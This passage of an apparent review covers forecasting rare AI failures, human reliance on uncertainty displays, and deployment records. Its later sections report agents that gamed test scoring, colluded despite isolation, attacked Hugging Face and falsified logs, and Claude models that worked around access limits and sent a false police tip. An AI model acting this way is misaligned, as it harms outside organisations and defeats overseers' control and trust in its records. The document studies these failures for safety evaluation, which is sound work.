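They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in different jobs and asked the model multiple-choice questions that offered it more power or protection from shutdown. When the bad choice was never the more likely one in the sample, forecasts of its highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for forecasts based on the bell curve. This advantage was much smaller than in the misuse tests.

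None of these tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast requires running the larger sample. Jones and colleagues expect that the line could extend to billions of prompts, but they did not test this. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of such methods, says that extrapolations are extremely difficult to evaluate in practice and concludes that theory should play the main role in judging new ones. For language models, the theory guarantees a straight line only if the scores follow the Gumbel pattern and the sample is large enough to reach the tail.

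### Why the forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors come from. Apart from a remainder that is small for some distributions, the error splits into three parts:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

The rank term is sampling noise, and it tends to make the forecast too high. The usual procedure treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but on the logarithmic scale it is on average as rare as a 1-in-1,780 event. The procedure therefore treats very high scores as too common, which makes the line too steep. Up to a scale factor, this noise is the same for every model.

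The curvature term, which depends on the model, appears when the tail is not straight. The line overestimates the risk if scores rise more and more slowly as prompts get rarer, and underestimates it if they rise faster and faster.

The occupancy term appears when use includes a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the test missed. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 is of this kind. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none, while a million uses will include about 200. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only ordinary prompts, and the forecast may be far too low. More careful fitting would not help if scores on ordinary prompts give no information about the dangerous ones.

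Schwarzer and Niekum took real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, about eight times as many, and underestimated it by a factor of about 60.

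Jones and colleagues found underestimates in only a third of their forecasts, possibly because their prompts were less varied than toxic messages from real users. A model wrote the prompts for each substance from a single instruction, so they probably resembled each other. When messages vary more, a small sample is more likely to miss a whole kind of message. If this explains the difference, their reported accuracy is a best case for prompts from the public.

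### Training a model to fail predictably

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small sample and a large one, use the small sample to forecast the highest scores in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In an early version of the training, forecast error fell sharply, but the highest chance of a failure on new cases rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore uses only corrections that would lower a prompt's risk.

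They tested it on a language model with 600 million parameters, instructed never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while the 891 prompts representing actual use usually contained at least one. On passwords that were not in the training data, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to keep the password safe cut the error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely.

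In a simulated maze with rare layouts full of traps, the special training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for better performance cut it by a factor of 15. The special training had an advantage only after the researchers applied a separate correction to both, which raised the factors to 52 for the special training and 26 for ordinary training.

These factors describe squared errors, so the errors themselves shrank by factors of roughly 4 to 8. The gain on real toxic prompts was smaller. The first attempts ruined the model's replies, but a gentler version kept them normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 (1.8 for the error itself). Its forecasts were better for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

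A trained model might also lower its score without becoming safer. The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to reveal the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by drawing 8,064 longer replies from larger versions of the model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

However, the training requires a large collection of prompts that includes the rare, dangerous kind. All the new passwords and mazes posed the same kinds of danger as those in training. The method can make forecasts from small samples more reliable once somebody has identified a danger, but there is no evidence that it helps with dangers nobody has thought to include. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is also unclear how well the method would work on a leading commercial system.

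### Whether tests contain the cases that fail

Every estimate in this section assumes that the tests include the kinds of cases that will fail in use. The CVaR guarantees from held-out data make a similar assumption about losses. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst risk on held-out prompts, but they had split the 7,725 rewordings at random. Nearly every request therefore had rewordings on both sides of the split, so the held-out prompts were new wordings of familiar requests.

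A much larger test by OpenAI gives the assumption some support. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply, and had a newer model write it instead. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and compared the rates with those after the newer model's release. Across several releases and about 1.3 million conversations, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

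The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that people's requests to one model were a fairly good guide to their requests to the next.

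For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were still no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half.

These failures were common enough to count, but Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%. They suggest combining records of what people actually ask with importance sampling, which means drawing more of the conversations where trouble is likely and then reweighting the results. They add that this could still fail if a new model can do things that older models could not, because old conversations would contain few requests that bring out the new behaviour.

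Attackers are another reason to doubt that past prompts will resemble future ones. They look for whatever works and repeat it, so a prompt that was one in a billion last month may be common this month. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts under such changes, but they suggest repeating the forecast during deployment as new prompts arrive. This would catch gradual changes better than sudden ones.

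A developer can at least calculate how many failures the missing cases could cause. Suppose one use in 100,000 is of a kind absent from the tests. Because the tests provide no evidence of how often those uses fail, all of them could. Ten billion uses could then include 100,000 such failures, even if the forecast for all other uses is perfect. To estimate the share of missing cases, the developer needs evidence from outside the tests, such as incident records from similar systems or experts' accounts of how the system could cause harm.

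## Experiments with people who see a system's uncertainty

In medicine, lending and sentencing, a person often makes the final decision after seeing a system's prediction. In these cases, an uncertainty estimate reduces harm only if it helps that person decide better. Researchers test this by showing groups of people the same predictions with different displays of uncertainty, or none, and comparing their decisions.

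### Measuring reliance on advice

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. A person sees the advice and can follow or reject it.

| | Advice is right (80 cases) | Advice is wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | 74 right decisions | 14 wrong decisions |
| Person rejects it | 6 wrong decisions | 6 right decisions |

This person makes 80 right decisions, the same as someone who always follows the system. In a yes-or-no task, the joint score is the system's own score, minus the right advice the person rejects, plus the wrong advice the person rejects (80 − 6 + 6). The joint score alone doesn't show that this person follows 70% of the wrong advice, so *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with 240 people, reports the four outcomes separately.

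People who agree with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so *Adjust for Trust* (2025) asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Among the cases where the advice differed from that first answer, it counted how often people switched to wrong advice and how often they failed to switch to correct advice.

### Overall accuracy or accuracy on similar cases

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Confidence Scores* that doctors need to know how reliable a system is for the patient in front of them. Their evidence is an experiment with 272 people, whose decisions improved when they were shown the system's accuracy on similar past cases but not when they were told its overall accuracy.

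Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) reported the original experiment in *Beyond Predictions*. Members of the American public used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. After each judgement, they learned whether they were right. The system was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
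| No advice | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after learning that the system is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without advice. Even the best group averaged just one more correct decision than someone who always followed the system. The researchers recruited the group without advice separately, so the fairer comparison is with people who saw only the prediction. People shown similar-case accuracy scored 2.5 points higher than that group, a difference that could be due to chance. Those shown the plain confidence score did at least as well, so the experiment gives no reason to replace it with similar-case accuracy.

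Behzad and colleagues chose the system's eight errors so that both displays gave a useful warning for four and were misleadingly high for the other four. The next table shows roughly how often a typical participant followed each kind of advice, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Advice | Prediction only | With confidence score | With similar-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 93% | 96% | 97% |
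| Wrong, display low | 62% | 50% | 48% |
| Wrong, display high | 84% | 94% | 91% |

Both displays helped people reject flagged errors but made them more likely to accept unflagged ones. For the confidence score, these two effects almost cancelled out, so nearly all the improvement came from people accepting correct advice more often.

In the later article, Gurney and colleagues describe the similar-case display as especially valuable when the system was wrong but confident. The original data conflict with this claim. People who saw that display followed the system's confident errors more often than people who saw only the prediction. They followed them slightly less often than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant.

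### Answer sets in human hands

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people make better decisions when they see conformal sets, which are sets of possible answers built to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. The researchers randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Within each task, one group had no help, one saw the model's three most likely answers, and one saw a conformal set. Both kinds of set contained the correct answer about equally often, but only the conformal sets were larger when the model was less certain.

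On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed answers. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the fixed answers. They did best when the conformal set contained a single answer. When the researchers made the sets larger without changing the model, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

However, no group saw the model's single best answer, which is what most systems display. On the emotion task that answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by copying it than they did with the sets. The model's best answer was also more accurate than people with sets on the name task, but not on the photographs. The sets did not show which answer the model rated most likely, which may have reduced people's accuracy. Babbar and co-authors had earlier compared sets with single answers, but they hand-picked images that favoured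 the sets, so their results are weak evidence about typical cases.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason for caution in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. They say it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to what a decision maker wants or to how that person will use a prediction set.

The benefits can also be unequal. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 600 people judged occupations from photographs or biographies, or emotions from recorded speech. Some saw sets built with one cut-off for everyone, while others saw sets with a separate cut-off for each group of people depicted, a common way to give every group equal coverage. The table shows the odds of a right answer relative to the odds for people without help, so 1 means no effect.

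| Who the case was about | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people in photographs | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Older people in photographs | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Women speaking | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Men speaking | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Equal coverage widened the gap between groups on all three tasks. If a group is harder for the model to predict, the sets for that group need more answers to reach the same coverage, and larger sets help people less. Many of the individual figures are imprecise, including the apparent harm for older people, but the pattern was consistent.

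The researchers recommend making sets similar in size across groups instead, but sets for the harder group will then omit the correct answer more often. The experiments counted every wrong answer equally, whereas in medicine, omitting a dangerous disease from a set could do far more harm than including an extra harmless one.

### How readers take "I'm not sure"

Chatbots usually express uncertainty in words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers, in experiments with 301 people. In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal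 probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy.

The other 179 people saw answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were much more confident when these phrases expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

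Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated correct answers from incorrect ones, but readers' own answers were no more accurate. Readers mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's original answer was right 39% of the time.

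Hedging does improve decisions in some circumstances. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment with 404 people and found that hedges reduced reliance on wrong answers to medical questions and increased accuracy. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." were more effective than impersonal ones.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared more detailed displays of uncertainty. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions each, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept an answer. One group saw no uncertainty, and the other groups saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the argument, or for each word.

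None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%, but they did change behaviour. People who saw uncertainty for each step searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw none, and followed fewer links. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking, although its numbers came from the same model as the answer. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree more with the model, whether it was right (88% against 82%) or wrong (58% against 47%).

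### Trials with professionals

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), one of two small studies of professionals from that year, had 16 healthcare professionals use a prototype shift-planning tool. They were significantly less confident in their decisions when the tool displayed uncertainty. Lower confidence could be an improvement if they had been overconfident, but it does not show whether their schedules got better or worse.

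*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a diagnostic assistant with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. The clinicians became significantly more confident, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. With so few clinicians, the study could easily have missed a useful gain in accuracy. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a display by how sure its users feel. Senior clinicians checked the assistant's output more actively than junior ones.

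Inexperienced users may therefore need a different display. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the researcher Orson Xu warns that an explanation that helps an expert can mislead a beginner, and that the people who could gain most from a system are often the most easily misled by it.

### Why the results differ

Experiments disagree about whether showing uncertainty helps people, partly because the system is wrong more often in some experiments than in others. Highlighting uncertain words did not improve accuracy when half the answers were wrong, because people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. If the model had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the highlighting would have raised their accuracy from about 79% to 83%.

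It also matters whether people and the system make the same mistakes. In the income task, people scored 78% alone and the system scored 80%, while people using the system with a confidence score did slightly better than either. In the skin-cancer task in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), the system was right in 12 of 15 cases and people alone were right 53% of the time. Most people correctly classified two of the three cases that the system got wrong, so they could in principle have corrected it, but people with the system did not beat the system alone. They needed to know which three cases to doubt, because being more sceptical in general would have made them reject good advice in the other twelve.

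A reader's expertise matters because a warning about uncertainty helps only if the reader knows a better answer or can find one. Steyvers and colleagues used exam questions that were too hard for most readers, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them replace it. A specialist could have replaced it or ordered a test.

Time pressure probably matters too, but these experiments do not isolate its effect. Conformal sets made people significantly faster on only one of the three tasks, and none of the displays in the medical-question experiment significantly changed how long people took. A busy doctor might use a display instead of checking, as some participants seem to have done with the step-by-step display. To test this, researchers would have to randomly vary both the time allowed and the display.

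### When the system passes cases to people

A system can also use its uncertainty to decide which cases to send to a person. The person then doesn't have to interpret a confidence score, but this approach relies on them doing better than the system on those cases.

Cases on which a system is uncertain are often hard for people too. In the 450-person trial, Cresswell and colleagues found that even people without help were less accurate on cases for which the model produced large sets. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time overall but only 75% of the time on referred cases, where the system is right 70% of the time. A hospital that uses the 90% figure would expect referral to raise accuracy on these cases by 20 percentage points, but the real gain would be 5. Chatrath and colleagues assumed in their agent audit that reviewers would get 90% of cases right, and real reviewers could fall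 short for the same reason.

A better rule would refer a case to a person when that person is likely to outperform the system by enough to justify the referral. These are not always the cases where the system is most uncertain. Babbar and co-authors proposed learning such a rule for a particular expert. Learning it requires records of that expert's decisions, including on cases the system would normally handle alone.

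A reviewer can become less accurate when the system refers too many cases. If a proper review takes five minutes, one person can complete 96 in an eight-hour day. If the system refers 300, either each gets about a minute and a half or most of them wait. Lowering the threshold for referral sends the reviewer more of the system's errors, but a rushed reviewer can miss a larger share of them. The choice of threshold should therefore reflect how the reviewer's accuracy changes with workload, which a hospital could measure by varying the number of referrals.

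When errors are rare, ordinary accuracy figures don't show whether reviewers are checking. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time. People who watch for rare events also tend to miss more of them as their attention fades. The experiments on displayed uncertainty are poorly suited to measuring this because they were short and errors were common. The income experiment took a median of 15 minutes, and the advice was wrong in a fifth of cases. The medical-question experiment took an average of 24 minutes, and the advice was wrong in half of cases. An operator could test reviewers during normal work by mixing in cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

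Referral also gives no protection against confident errors, such as most of GPT-5.6 Sol's in Sánchez's audit, because the reviewer never sees them.

### Rare errors with large losses

Most of these experiments score every mistake equally. In the income task, participants could earn a bonus of up to $4 for 40 decisions, or about 10 cents each. A display that improves accuracy can still increase total loss if some mistakes are much worse than others.

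In the income results, the confidence score prevented about 1.6 ordinary mistakes per 40 cases for a typical participant, by helping people accept correct advice and reject the errors it flagged. But it also led them to accept about 0.4 more of the system's confident errors. If accepting a confident error were more than about four and a half times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the display would do more harm than good, even though it raised the average score by 3.5 points.

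Testing this with realistically rare errors would take a very large experiment. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 150 confident errors in each group to detect a rise from 84% to 94% in the share that people accept. If one recommendation in 1,000 is a confident error, each group would have to make 150,000 decisions, which would take 3,750 people making 40 decisions each.

Making errors more common reduces the cost, but it also changes the behaviour under study, because people who see a mistake every few minutes have reason to stay alert. A better design might give each person a long run of good advice, so that they learn to trust the system, and then one confident error with a large penalty. About 150 people per group would be enough. Clinicians could do this in a simulator, where the consequences would resemble those of their work more than losing a 10-cent bonus does,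 although they would still know that no patient was at risk.

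## Records of deployed systems

Unlike simulations, records of deployed systems show what happened to actual patients, passengers and companies. But nobody controls which cases arise, and the organisation that keeps the records often also runs the system.

### A sepsis alert in a new hospital

Epic, which sells patient-record software, supplied many hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold score of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

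The 95% interval for the Michigan AUROC was narrow, from 0.62 to 0.64. Epic's figures could have had equally narrow intervals and still predicted performance at Michigan poorly, because such intervals account only for sampling error, not for differences between hospitals. The evaluations may also have used different definitions of sepsis, so changes in the patients may not explain the whole drop in AUROC.

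In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model ranked patients about as well as chance when they counted only the scores from before doctors began treatment. A likely explanation is that the scores partly reflected the doctors' suspicions, which leave traces in the patient's record, such as orders for tests. An evaluation that includes later scores credits the model with detecting what doctors already suspected.

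An estimate of the model's uncertainty might have warned users, but few clinical systems seem to provide one. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025) conclude that uncertainty methods are not yet common practice in clinical applications. They surveyed published research rather than the software that hospitals run, so they do not say what share of deployed systems report uncertainty. They also list reasons why a new hospital's data may differ from a model's training data, including missing values and different documentation practices.

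A model's uncertainty estimates can fail along with its predictions in a new setting. In the kidney-disease study described earlier, coverage fell sharply on a second dataset, though that was a test on stored data rather than a record of care. A hospital can get more direct evidence by running a new model for a few months with its output hidden from doctors, then comparing its stated uncertainty with patients' outcomes.

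### Driverless taxis

American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. One company, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars have driven without a human driver, which was 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The counts in the table follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals come from a standard calculation that treats the human crash rate as exactly known.

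| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than local human drivers. The comparison depends partly on an estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police, which Waymo uses to adjust the human rate upward. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

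The serious-injury figure depends on only three crashes. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it cannot obtain the police report in time, so the true number may be higher. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. Results for single cities are even less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes.

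Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison with human drivers. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Even with no deaths, the distance would be just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires.

An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found a smaller but still large reduction. The researchers work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Companies had to report even trivial contact during the study period, whereas human drivers often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read the company's description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes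 involving automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024, they judged that 22% definitely or possibly met this standard.

Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The smaller reduction is understandable because a car has less control over the driver behind it. The comparison covers about 50 million Waymo miles, according to CBT News. The reports for those years include no fatal crash, but at the national rate one would expect only about half a death over that distance.

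The results by city depend heavily on the human benchmark. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the institute found crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's figures for injury crashes show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two sources cover different years and different kinds of crash. Waymo also weights the human rate by district, while Teoh and colleagues use rates for whole urban areas. The narrow intervals in the table omit the uncertainty from these choices, just as the intervals for the sepsis model omitted differences between hospitals.

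Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, when there is nobody inside to injure. This probably explains little of the reduction in injuries, because crashes that deployed an airbag were also 82% less frequent, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The comparison excludes motorways, and Waymo's cities have little snow, so the results are a poor guide to safety in either setting.

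Waymo's cars can also request help from remote staff in difficult or rare situations, which resembles the abstention described earlier. The crash rate therefore depends on both the cars and the staff, and a fleet with the same software but fewer staff could have a different rate. The published intervals describe uncertainty about the fleet's crash rate, not how well each car detects its own uncertainty.

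### Weather beyond the training data

Weather forecasters learn within days whether they were right, so they can check calibration much more thoroughly than hospitals or car companies. To make an ensemble forecast, they run a model many times with slightly different starting conditions or random inputs. If 10 of 50 runs produce a storm, the forecast probability of a storm is 20%.

*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes GenCast, an AI system trained on weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested on 2019. GenCast did better than the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' conventional ensemble, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast time. The European Centre has run its own AI ensemble alongside the conventional one since July 2025.

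Scores like these come mostly from ordinary days. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, examined heat, cold and wind that broke the records in the training data. On these events, the European Centre's conventional model had smaller errors than three leading AI models. The AI models underestimated temperatures during record heat, and their errors grew with the margin over the old record.

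Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell can favour a model that predicts records too often. This matters less here because the AI models also predicted too few records overall. A more important limit is that each AI model gave a single forecast, so the study does not show whether an AI ensemble would have assigned the record a reasonable probability, which someone planning for a heatwave needs to know.

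In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all category 3 to 5 hurricanes from an AI model's training data. The retrained model could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from storms in other basins. Data from another region can therefore sometimes fill a gap in the local record, but only if the event has already happened somewhere.

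### Agents that acted outside their tasks

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt went to OpenAI's offices to study the incident and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

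OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks in the test were impossible to complete in the required way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on their shared message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was out of bounds.

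The 700 failures were not independent. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a one-in-a-million chance of starting an attack, so an experiment with all of them has about a 1% chance of producing one. If the agents cannot influence each other, an attack will almost certainly involve a single agent, and the worst 1% of experiments will average about one attacker. If the first attacker recruits 700 others, that average rises to about 700. Tests of single agents would give the same result in both cases.

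Wijk and colleagues had unusually good evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts that contained the agents' reasoning. They estimate that these transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and the investigators had only six days on site, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. They found that Sol made errors and described the agents too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

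The agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts. The changes investigators found were all small, obvious experiments, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot. A log is much weaker evidence about a system that can alter it, so developers need to keep at least one copy where the system can't reach it.

Anthropic has reported that its Claude models attacked real organisations during evaluations in which a misconfiguration had given the models access to the open internet. In September, Anthropic judged that this behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to conduct a cyberattack. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, covers milder cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around limits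 on what it could reach. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier attacks. The October cases do not contradict the September judgement, which concerned attacks, but they show that some unintended actions occur outside cybersecurity tests. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to protect the organisations, so outsiders cannot easily check its assessment of the harm.

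### Known failures and unlisted ones

Some failures in these records were familiar but happened more often than expected. In OpenAI's simulated deployment, described earlier, researchers greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would misuse a web browser as a calculator. They had already defined the behaviour and knew how to count it, so they could correct their estimate. The sepsis model's missed cases are similar, since hospitals know that an alert can miss patients.

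A failure that nobody has listed has no estimated rate to correct. Nobody tracks how often it occurs, so its omission does not show up as a surprising count, and the system's total estimated risk excludes it. Improving the estimates for the listed failures can create false confidence by making the total look more precise.

The attack on Hugging Face falls partly between the two. Researchers had already discussed agents that cheat on tests and agents that cooperate against their developer's wishes, but the combination was unfamiliar. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company to find out how a test was scored. One of the three investigators later wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

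The investigation includes no earlier estimate of the probability of an event like this, which would have been the most useful kind of risk estimate. Its seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what they did and why, but not whether anyone had foreseen the event. Anthropic, a different company from the one whose models were involved, addressed a related risk in a pilot report (2025). It argued that its frontier models of summer 2025 did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

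That conclusion does not cover OpenAI's agents or models released in 2026, so the July attack does not refute it. The later incidents involving Claude caused no catastrophe and don't test it either. But the report set aside "test-hardcoding", in which a model writes code to pass a test without solving the problem, as a separate issue from sabotage. In the OpenAI case, attempts to cheat a test led to a real attack. A developer who estimates the two risks separately could miss that one can lead to the other.

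Statisticians can estimate how often unlisted failures will appear, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If a log contains 200 incidents and 10 kinds appear only once, the estimate is 5%.

The method assumes that the next incident comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones and that the log is a fair sample. A new model, or a change that lets previously isolated agents communicate, breaks the first assumption. The estimate also depends on how finely incidents are divided into kinds, and it doesn't predict how harmful a new kind will be. It could still help the developer of a slowly changing system decide whether a list of failures is nearly complete.

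Whether a failure will recur depends on its cause, which cannot be determined from failure counts alone. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Wijk and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so there were signs two months before the attack.

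### How records can mislead

An incident enters a record only if somebody notices and reports it. None of the organisations that Claude attacked had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them, according to Fortune (2026). The number of known incidents therefore depends on how hard developers search as well as on how often their systems misbehave. A company that finds 80% of its 10 incidents would report eight, while a less safe company that finds 10% of its 40 would report only four. To correct for this, an auditor could plant incidents in the logs and measure what share each company finds, though the planted incidents would have to be as hard to spot as real ones.

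A failure count also needs a denominator, the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. No national rule requires driverless companies to publish their mileage, and companies other than Waymo publish little or none, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for them.

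A user needs an agent's failure rate under the conditions in which it will work, so even a known denominator can be the wrong one. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search that uncovered the attacks by Claude. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but all four cases came from evaluations by a single outside partner, in which the models had instructions to attack targets and an internet connection that they were told did not exist. If only 1,000 of the transcripts came from such conditions, the rate under those conditions would be four in 1,000.

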